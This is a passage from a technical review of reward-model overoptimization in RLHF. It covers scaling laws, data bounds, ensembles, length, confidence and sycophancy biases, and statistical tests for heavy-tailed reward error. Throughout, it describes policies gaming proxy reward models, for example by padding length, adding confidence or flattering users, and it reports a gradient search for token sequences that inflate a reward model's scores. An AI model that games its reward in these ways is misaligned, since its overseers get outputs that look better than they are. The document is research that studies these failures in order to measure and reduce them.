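Overoptimization could also happen because the reward model is too small, or has seen too few comparisons, to learn the gold reward well enough. If so, the problem should shrink steadily as reward models and datasets grow. It does, but limited capacity and data don't explain why gold reward falls instead of leveling off.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

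When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, both constants in the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), a single α fit every size, so larger proxies differed only in having a smaller β. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

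Small changes in the reinforcement learning β have large effects because the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Suppose α/β is 3 for one proxy, and a larger proxy has the same α but a β that is a quarter lower, so its ratio is 4. The KL divergence at the larger proxy's peak is then 7.4 times as large, and the peak is about twice as high. These ratios are illustrative, not fitted.

More data also helped, though α and β varied less cleanly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't start improving with substantially less data. Gao and colleagues report that other internal OpenAI findings contradicted this last result, so it may be specific to their setup.

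They also checked whether the small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps. A model that always gives even odds has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

| Training | Validation loss | Improvement over even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, and it didn't change the gold reward after optimization. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, so these proxies lacked information about the gold reward rather than training time.

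### Equal loss does not guarantee equal robustness

If overoptimization depends only on how well the proxy has learned the gold reward, two proxies with the same validation loss should resist optimization equally well, even if one is large and trained on little data and the other is small and trained on a lot. Gao and colleagues tested this by plotting validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000, and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

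Later experiments count against it. In the runs by Coste and colleagues, small differences in validation loss did not predict which of five otherwise identical proxies would overoptimize. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, with human preference data, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size that differed only in their random seeds.

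On held-out Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each model gave its picks much higher scores than models from other pretraining runs gave those same summaries, and larger models still showed this gap.

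Average loss or accuracy is therefore at best a rough guide to robustness. It can distinguish a 3-million-parameter proxy from a 3-billion-parameter one, but the rare errors that strong selection finds barely affect it.

### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a proxy sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy were similar.

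Under best-of-n, equal KL divergence means equal n. The two policies must therefore have been similarly likely to produce answers that the proxy overrated, even though one wrote better answers on average. This is consistent with the turnover depending mainly on the reward model. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews findings of this kind and contrasts them with reinforcement learning studies in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy reward and lower true reward.

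The same review notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter one under direct alignment algorithms. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### How much reward can M comparisons buy?

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on gold reward from the amount of preference data. Their model treats answers as a large collection of items whose gold rewards are independent normal variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer a candidate with probability p. The policy sees M comparisons between pairs of answers, then picks a candidate. Its gain over a policy that ignores reward is at most

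σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence it may spend. The K part is the general bound on any policy's gain for normal gold rewards. The part with M has a separate proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected gold reward is still μ.
2. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best candidate among the answers that appear in the data. On average there are at most 2pM such candidates.
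3. Let Z be the best candidate's gold reward minus μ, or zero if no candidate beats μ. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these candidates, where R is a candidate's gold reward. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives an expected gain of at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy draws a random subset of about e^K candidates from these answers and picks the highest-ranked one. It stays within K nats and gains about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both K and the number of ranked candidates are large. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds then differ by a factor of about √2. The same result holds with noisy comparisons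 if the policy ranks answers by their share of wins, although this may take more data.

The bound implies steeply diminishing returns. If every answer is a candidate for every prompt (p = 1), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. If only one answer in a thousand is a candidate (p = 0.001), the same increase raises the ceiling from 1.3σ to 3.6σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget doesn't raise the ceiling.

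To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model, then fitted a + b·f(M) to the highest gold reward each proxy reached. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, clean labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These results rule out growth like M or √M but hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. If those two functions agree at both ends of this range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, log M fit slightly better for this proxy. Paired tests did favor √(log M) for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies trained on clean labels.

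Larger datasets in this design also have more prompts and allow more training steps. Each prompt supplies 300 comparisons and each step uses 600, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and allows one step, while the largest covers 1,000 prompts and allows 500 steps. The measured gains could come from any combination of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training.

### Why missing information alone gives a plateau

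In the model of Aouad and colleagues, gold reward never falls. Their proofs use a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward in light of all the comparisons. For any policy that chooses on the basis of those comparisons, it follows that

expected gold reward = expected proxy reward

In their model, a larger KL budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower gold reward either. They warn that growing the KL budget faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but in the model the extra budget is useless, not harmful. Their experiments fit only the highest point of each curve, so they don't settle whether real gold reward falls.

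A decline therefore requires a proxy that is overconfident as well as inaccurate. In the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar answers of equal quality, large errors on the unfamiliar 1% cut gold reward to 0.66 at a threshold that one answer in 940 passed. Multiplying the proxy's scores for unfamiliar answers by 0.1 turns them into expected gold rewards. This adds no information, but the top one in 940 answers now has an average gold reward of 3.3, and gold reward rises at every threshold.

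The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this kind of caution, because it hardly constrains scores for unfamiliar answers. The recalibration that Gao and colleagues used doesn't guarantee it either, because it multiplies all of a proxy's scores by the same factor.

Limited capacity and data explain why reward models make errors and why larger ones make fewer. They can't replace the other explanations, because the decline in true reward also depends on which answers receive unjustifiably high scores.

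### Does smooth scaling count against heavy tails?

The smooth decrease in β is compatible with heavy-tailed error that gets smaller as proxies grow. It is also compatible with light-tailed error, for example if larger proxies gave the same misleading bonus to fewer answers. The trend does not favor either explanation because capacity can change the size or frequency of errors without determining whether their tail is heavy or light.

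The speed of the decline is more informative. The table below extends the earlier calculation, which used t-distributed error, to a proxy whose errors are a quarter as large. The last column applies the best-of-n formula to the same peak.

| Standard deviation of the error | Peak | Half of the peak gain lost | Half lost, according to the best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n ≈ 40 (2.7 nats) | n ≈ 900 (5.8 nats) | 7.9 nats |
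| 0.25 | n ≈ 1,000 (5.9 nats) | n ≈ 25,000 (9.1 nats) | 17 nats |

Cutting the error to a quarter delays the peak, but gold reward still loses half of its gain within about three nats after it. In the formula, the length of the decline is proportional to the KL divergence at the peak, so gold reward takes much longer to fall with the better proxy. If the error is heavy-tailed with a fixed shape, gold reward should therefore peak later with larger proxies and then fall more abruptly than the formula implies.

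One formula fits the published curves for proxies of many sizes, which counts slightly against this version of the heavy-tail explanation. The evidence is weak because the experiments stopped at about 10 nats, and under the formula only a proxy that peaked before 3.4 nats would have lost half its gain by then. The tail could also change shape as proxies grow.

### What ensembles do to the turnover

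Combining reward models of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, adds no new information about the gold reward. Yet Coste and colleagues removed the decline in best-of-n runs by taking the lowest of five models' scores or penalizing disagreement among them. The comparisons therefore contained enough information to avoid the decline, at least up to n = 12,500, but a single proxy did not use it well.

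The benefit of ensembling added to those of larger proxies and more data. With a quarter of the comparisons mislabeled, Coste and colleagues used best-of-12,500 to select answers with an ensemble and with a single proxy. With the disagreement penalty, the ensemble's answer had the higher gold score 61% of the time for proxies with 7 million parameters, 58% for 44 million and 74% for 1.3 billion. If limited capacity caused most of the errors that ensembles correct, this advantage should have shrunk as the proxies grew.

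Disagreement among the five proxies also grew as the policy exploited them. When PPO optimized the average score with mislabeled data, the variance between proxies rose to about 2.5 times its initial value. With the disagreement penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining scores from one formula:

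cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the reward models, r is a model's score for the answer, and β is the KL penalty coefficient. The formula approaches the average score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. To second order, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. With five models and β = 0.01, the small penalty that Coste and colleagues used, the formula's value is within 0.016 of the lowest score. When the KL penalty is weak, answers should therefore be scored almost as cautiously as possible.

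The choice between the average and the lowest score also affects the error tail. If five proxies have independent errors with a 1/x³ tail, the average error exceeds a high level x only about 1/25 as often as a single error does, but its tail still shrinks like 1/x³. The lowest of the five errors has a tail that shrinks like 1/x¹⁵. Heavy-tailed errors that vary with the seed would explain why Coste and colleagues saw a decline on mislabeled data with the average score but not with the lowest. Rare, bounded errors would also explain it, because an error in one proxy can raise the average but not the lowest score.

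However, Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules. Taking the average usually performed best or nearly best, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. Their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 64, where very rare errors matter less, so both results can be right.

They also found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning seed. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the same human preferences, judged the selected summaries against the initial policy's. With the largest reward models and n = 64, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores often fell for single models and for ensembles with shared pretraining. For ensembles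 with different pretraining, they fell only when the members had the smallest size, 220 million parameters, so more capacity and more varied errors both helped to prevent the decline.

Even these ensembles didn't eliminate overoptimization. The decline under reinforcement learning was larger when measured with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, than with the T5 judge. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxies can share their errors and miss part of the decline.

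Ensembles that need less compute can work too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers. With a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 15 epochs of PPO, the three-output model performed about as well as the full ensemble, while a single reward model overoptimized.

Recent theory specifies when averaging should help. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as the number m of averaged reward models grows, the resulting policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy optimized on the gold reward itself, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√m. That can happen only if the models' errors cancel out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider errors that may be correlated.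 If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average score has error variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the error falls by only 23%, and adding more models can't bring the total reduction above 29%. Afrin and Shihab also bound the expected loss from choosing the highest-scoring of n answers instead of the truly best one. The bound is proportional to √(log n), but it requires errors with tails about as light as a normal distribution's, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed error. They prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share, because it doesn't change how much they disagree.

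## The case for length preference and other systematic biases

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share an error because they learned the same shortcut. Length is the shortcut researchers have studied most. Under the systematic-bias explanation, overoptimization comes from identifiable, measurable features such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. A moderate amount of such a feature may improve answers, or at least accompany good ones, but optimization keeps adding more.

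### A small model with no heavy tail

The following model is an original illustration. Let L be an answer's length, in standard deviations from the initial policy's average, and let Q be the quality of its content. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. Suppose that

gold reward: V = Q + L − (L² − 1)

proxy reward: U = Q + L

Extra length raises gold reward until an answer is half a standard deviation longer than average, and lowers it after that. The proxy has learned that longer answers tend to be better, which is true of the initial policy's answers, but it hasn't learned that too much length lowers gold reward. U is the least-squares linear approximation to V on the initial policy's answers, so a reward model that could represent only linear effects would have this flaw however much data it was trained on.

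The error is L² − 1, which has a light tail that shrinks roughly like e^(−x/2). The table shows the averages under best-of-n for a policy whose answers initially average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50.

| n | Length (tokens) | Proxy reward | Content quality Q | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 254 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 289 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 315 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.23 |
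| 10,000 | 336 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −1.52 |
| 60,000 | 351 | 6.04 | 3.02 | −2.6 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 10 and drops below the baseline a little after n = 600. Independent error could not push best-of-n below the baseline, but here the proxy reward overrates the longest answers, which are also bad. The content keeps improving as n grows, but excess length eventually outweighs the improvement. If lengths were lognormal instead of normal, the same formulas would give a heavy-tailed error, so a length preference doesn't show whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed.

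The curve also has the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with d(2.28 − 0.98d) matching every row to within about 0.03. The form is exact for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Reweighting answers by e^(λU) shifts the averages of Q and L from 0 to λ, at a KL divergence of λ², so d = λ and gold reward is 2d − d². The squared term appears because the harm grows with the square of the excess length.

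The agreement is closer here than in the earlier example with t-distributed error, where gold reward fell quickly and then flattened. But the quadratic harm is an assumption, and a different penalty for long answers would produce a different curve. The model also predicts the same form for reinforcement learning, but a logarithmic formula fitted those measurements.

If length bias were the proxy's only flaw, removing it should end the decline. With U = Q, gold reward at n = 1,000 is 3.24 instead of −0.23. Up to n = 6, however, the biased proxy gives slightly better results, because a moderate increase in length helps.

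### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the proxy reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They then grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the proxy reward before and after PPO within each bin. The average of these differences estimates how much PPO would have raised the reward if answer lengths had not changed.

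| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the initial policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
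| Correlation of proxy reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a larger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the share was 15%. The share was higher on Stack, possibly because the initial answers there were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. Its formula was 1 − |length/T − 1|, with a target length T of 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset, so it penalized answers longer than the target. Length alone did not produce the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the initial policy won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though on WebGPT these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive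 padding and led the policy to write more descriptive answers.

The last two rows of the table show how a slight tendency in the data can become a strong preference in the reward model. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet proxy reward had a 0.72 correlation with length. During training, the reward models' confidence remained low on most comparisons. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

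The researchers also discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. On Stack, this changed the correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO against the new reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the initial policy's. These answers beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time, so the preference for length had lowered quality. On RLCD, however, the correlation hardly changed, and the new policy beat ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

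These experiments compare policies before and after training and do not measure how quality changes with KL divergence. They are strong evidence about what makes proxy reward rise, but weaker evidence about why gold reward falls, because the policies that wrote longer answers still beat the initial policy.

### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the length preference during reward model training. Their reward model has two output layers on top of a shared network, one giving a quality score and the other a length score. The sum of the two scores has to predict human choices, and training also minimizes

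|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

A further term pushes the weights of the two layers toward being orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

After training on 22,065 human comparisons, the quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. The correction lowered accuracy on test comparisons only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. The corrected reward model still picked the wrong answer more than half the time when the better answer was shorter. This may be because the correction used correlations pooled over many prompts, which can be zero even if the reward model gives a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

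GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers with the initial policy's. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar average lengths. From 210 tokens upward, the best policies trained on the quality score did better than the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight student raters agreed, and the advantage grew with length. So policies trained on an ordinary reward model miss some quality because of its preference for length. Comparisons at similar lengths do not show whether gold reward would still peak and decline as KL divergence grows.

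### Biases in current reward models

More recent reward models don't all prefer long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either version. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, while several newer models preferred it less often. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

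The same study found several other biases:

- **Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Agreement with the user.** Even on questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it favored a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Position.** In lists of options, accuracy varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer.
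- **Familiar style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

Researchers also test for formatting bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the better answer has the plainer style, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks.

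Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that represents the feature behind each bias and subtracting it. This worked for length, confidence and, in three of the models, position. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with correct ones.

A bias in the reward model explains the decline only if optimization pushes the biased feature far enough to do harm. When Fein and colleagues ran best-of-64 on the math problems, their correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias did little damage in these models at this modest amount of optimization.

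### Length control without an end to the decline

The main evidence against length as a complete explanation comes from summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model both with standard DPO and with a correction that in effect subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each token. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but the model overoptimized with or without it. They write that the correction "might even exacerbate" the problem.

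At small KL divergence, the corrected model had a lower win rate than the standard one, but a higher win rate after adjusting for length. Similarly, in the small model above, removing length from the proxy lowers gold reward when there is little optimization, because some extra length is useful. But the correction also ends the decline in that model, which it did not do in the DPO runs, so something other than a linear preference for length must have contributed to the decline there.

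Rafailov and colleagues also measured how strongly the implicit reward depended on length. For answers to held-out prompts, they fitted

log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = γ · length + remainder

and recorded how much of the variance length explained. Length explained more in smaller models, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. The effect of model size fits the idea that limited capacity makes a model rely on simple features. If larger proxies in the gold-model experiments also relied less on such features, that would help to explain why their gold reward bent down less sharply.

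The effect of the KL budget fits the length explanation poorly, since length explained most of the implicit reward when there had been little optimization and win rates had not yet fallen. Length could still have done harm later, because the share of the reward it explains can shrink while answers keep getting longer. Earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite found that answers lengthened throughout DPO training, even after the win rate had stopped improving.

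This counter-evidence is limited because the length-control comparison covers only one model size and one linear correction, and the decline under DPO may have different causes from the decline in ordinary RLHF.

### Other biases can take over

Defenders of the systematic-bias explanation can reply that removing one bias lets the others grow. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) work out how this can happen when features are jointly normal and the proxy adds them up. Under the optimal policy with KL coefficient β, removing a feature that had weight 1 in the proxy changes the mean of every other feature by −1/β times its covariance with the removed feature.

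For example, suppose the proxy gives equal weight to length and confidence, each with variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes words. Rewarding length then holds confidence back, and optimization raises average confidence by only 0.5/β. Removing length from the proxy doubles the increase to 1/β.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a current 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran four seeds for each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

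| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward model moved from length to confidence. However, the increase in stated confidence was small, and the large drop in accuracy elsewhere could also be a direct effect of forcing answers to be shorter. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the initial policy's level, so the penalty caused the damage. The experiment therefore shows that a length correction can make a policy worse, as Rafailov and colleagues suspected in their own runs. It doesn't show a second bias sustaining a decline that length had started.

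Length also correlates with flattery. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were on average about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A reward model that penalizes length could therefore encourage flattery, although the length penalty in the reinforcement learning experiment had no significant effect on flattery.

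Standard tests can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality, even if the testers know the true reward. In their proof, the same reward model and correction lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the initial policy.

They also retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On a chat benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias.

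If every decline in gold reward that remains after controlling for length counts as evidence of some other bias, no experiment can refute the explanation. To make a testable claim, its defenders have to name the other feature in advance and show that it grows as gold reward falls. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with the measurements needed to show that the bias had not moved to another feature.

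### When the gold model shares the bias

Gold-model experiments may not reveal all the damage from a bias. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from the gold model's labels and shared its GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model overvalues length, a proxy that copies this preference makes no error as the experiment measures it.

The small model shows how much this could hide. Suppose that V is what people really want, but the gold model has learned only half of the penalty for excess length:

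gold model's score = Q + L − ½(L² − 1)

Under best-of-n, this score peaks at about 2.2 near n = 300 and is still 1.7 at n = 60,000, so an experimenter would see a late and gentle decline. But real quality peaks at n = 10 and is 2.6 below the baseline by n = 60,000.

A bias shared by the proxy and gold reward models can't explain the decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured, since it raises both scores together. Length could have caused that decline only if the proxies overvalued it more than the gold model did. The results on human preference data don't carry over directly, because they concern how reward models differ from people, not from another reward model.

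Language models used as judges raise the same difficulty. Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may prefer long answers, and Chen and colleagues note that a policy can exploit biases shared by the judge and the reward model. If GPT-4 favored longer summaries in the DPO experiments, that could explain why the length-corrected model had a lower win rate at small KL divergence. That preference alone would not explain why the model's win rate still peaked and then fell.

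## Tests of the tail explanation so far

Anyone with access to a reward model can test part of the heavy-tail explanation by examining the model's scores, and Kwa and colleagues did this for two open models. The best-of-n runs by Gao and colleagues allow another test, because proxy reward rises much faster with n when its tail is heavy. Two groups have also deliberately given a reward a heavy tail to see how this affects reinforcement learning.

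### Sampled scores look mostly light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues chose two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test. The smaller, from the OpenAssistant project, builds on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

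To judge the tails, they plotted the sorted scores against the values that a normal or an exponential distribution would give. A straight line means a match. The exponential plot is the more useful of the two here because the exponential distribution lies at the border between light and heavy tails. They also used the Hill estimator, a standard measure of power-law tails, which compares the k highest scores with the next one down:

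H = (1/k) · Σ log(U₍ᵢ₎ / U₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over the k highest scores

If the tail shrinks like 1/x^a, H settles near 1/a. If the tail is light, H drifts toward zero as the threshold rises.

| Reward model | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B | Written by Llama | Approximately normal, with a longer lower tail; lighter than exponential; H does not settle |
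| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Heavier than normal; one outlier on the exponential plot; H near 0.20 over part of its range |

The last row is ambiguous. Taken at face value, H = 0.20 means a tail that shrinks like 1/x⁵, which is heavy enough to cause a decline in some of the best-of-n simulations. But normally distributed scores can give a similar value. The Hill estimator uses ratios of scores, so it depends on where zero is, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In a calculation done for this report, the top 1% of a normal sample gives H = 0.13 if the average score is zero and H = 0.21 if the average is one standard deviation below zero. Kwa and colleagues also regard the Hill estimate as consistent with a light tail.

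They give more weight to the scores of Llama's texts than to those of random token sequences, because Llama is a more realistic initial policy. This is the right priority, since a heavy tail is defined in terms of the initial policy's answers.

### What a sample of 16,000 can miss

The Llama sample is large enough to rule out some heavy tails. If gold reward is standard normal and the error follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, about three of the 16,000 answers should have errors above 10. Errors that large would stand out on any of the plots. The rare bonus of 10 points for one answer in a thousand would appear about 16 times.

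Smaller or rarer errors could go undetected. With a standard deviation of only 0.25, the same t-distributed error still makes best-of-n lose half of its peak gain by about n = 25,000, but a sample of 16,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing a score above 5. A flaw that affects one answer in 100,000 would be absent from 85% of such samples, but best-of-60,000 would draw at least one flawed answer 45% of the time.

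The texts also differ from those in overoptimization experiments. Llama continued random tokens instead of answering instructions, and the sample pools texts with many different openings. An overoptimization curve depends on how scores vary among answers to the same prompt. If scores have a heavy tail on only a few prompts, pooling dilutes it. Gao and colleagues also used different proxy reward models from these two to produce their curves.

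### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

The explanation concerns the error X, but Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward U. If error is independent of quality, this hardly matters. Let m be the median gold reward. Whenever V is at least m and X exceeds u − m, the proxy reward exceeds u. Hence

P(U > u) ≥ ½ · P(X > u − m)

An independent error with a heavy tail therefore always gives the proxy a heavy tail, so a light-tailed proxy excludes it.

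Without independence, there is one way for a heavy-tailed error to hide. An error above x requires either a proxy reward above x/2 or a gold reward below −x/2, so

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2)

If the proxy's upper tail is light, the error can have a heavy upper tail only if gold reward has a heavy lower tail. Some disastrous answers would have to escape low proxy scores, such as one with a gold reward of −50 and a proxy reward of 1. Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote that heavy tails in error and gold reward could cancel in this way, but they consider it unusual and don't expect it in practice. Such answers would also have to be common among those with the highest proxy scores, or optimization would not favor them. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted for four prompts had longer lower tails, but their mild skewness doesn't suggest values that extreme.

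### A search for extreme scores

Random sampling is a slow way to find extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them directly. They looked for 133-token sequences with high Starling scores using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise a score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, equivalent to a probability of roughly one in 24,000 for each token.

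They then calculated how much a policy could gain from this sequence. If it wrote the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, then

KL ≈ 0.01 · (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

gain in average proxy reward = 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019

The paper reports a gain of 0.026, which doesn't match these inputs. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping only the highest-scoring answers would gain far more for the same KL divergence. A divergence of 13.35 nats is enough to keep only the best answer in 630,000, which would give a gain of nearly 5 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

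The sequence's low score matters more here than its low probability, because many variants might score equally well and a policy that could write any of them would need less KL divergence. Answers that appear 1% of the time must score 100 points above average to raise average reward by one point, but the search found nothing even 2 points above average.

A better search might find a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and that they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble in some situations. Zhang and colleagues studied a policy trained under a KL penalty to exploit a different open reward model. The policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, while a second reward model's ratings rose and then fell. However, the theorems about KL penalties concern the tail under the initial policy, not the exploiting policy.

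### Another meaning of "heavy tail"

Later work also applies the Hill estimator to reward models, but to measure something else. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap between a score and the maximum:

P(1 − score ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ)

They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. With κ = 10, for example, 63% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with one in 10²⁰ when κ = 0.1. All of these distributions are light-tailed by the usual definition, because their scores are bounded.

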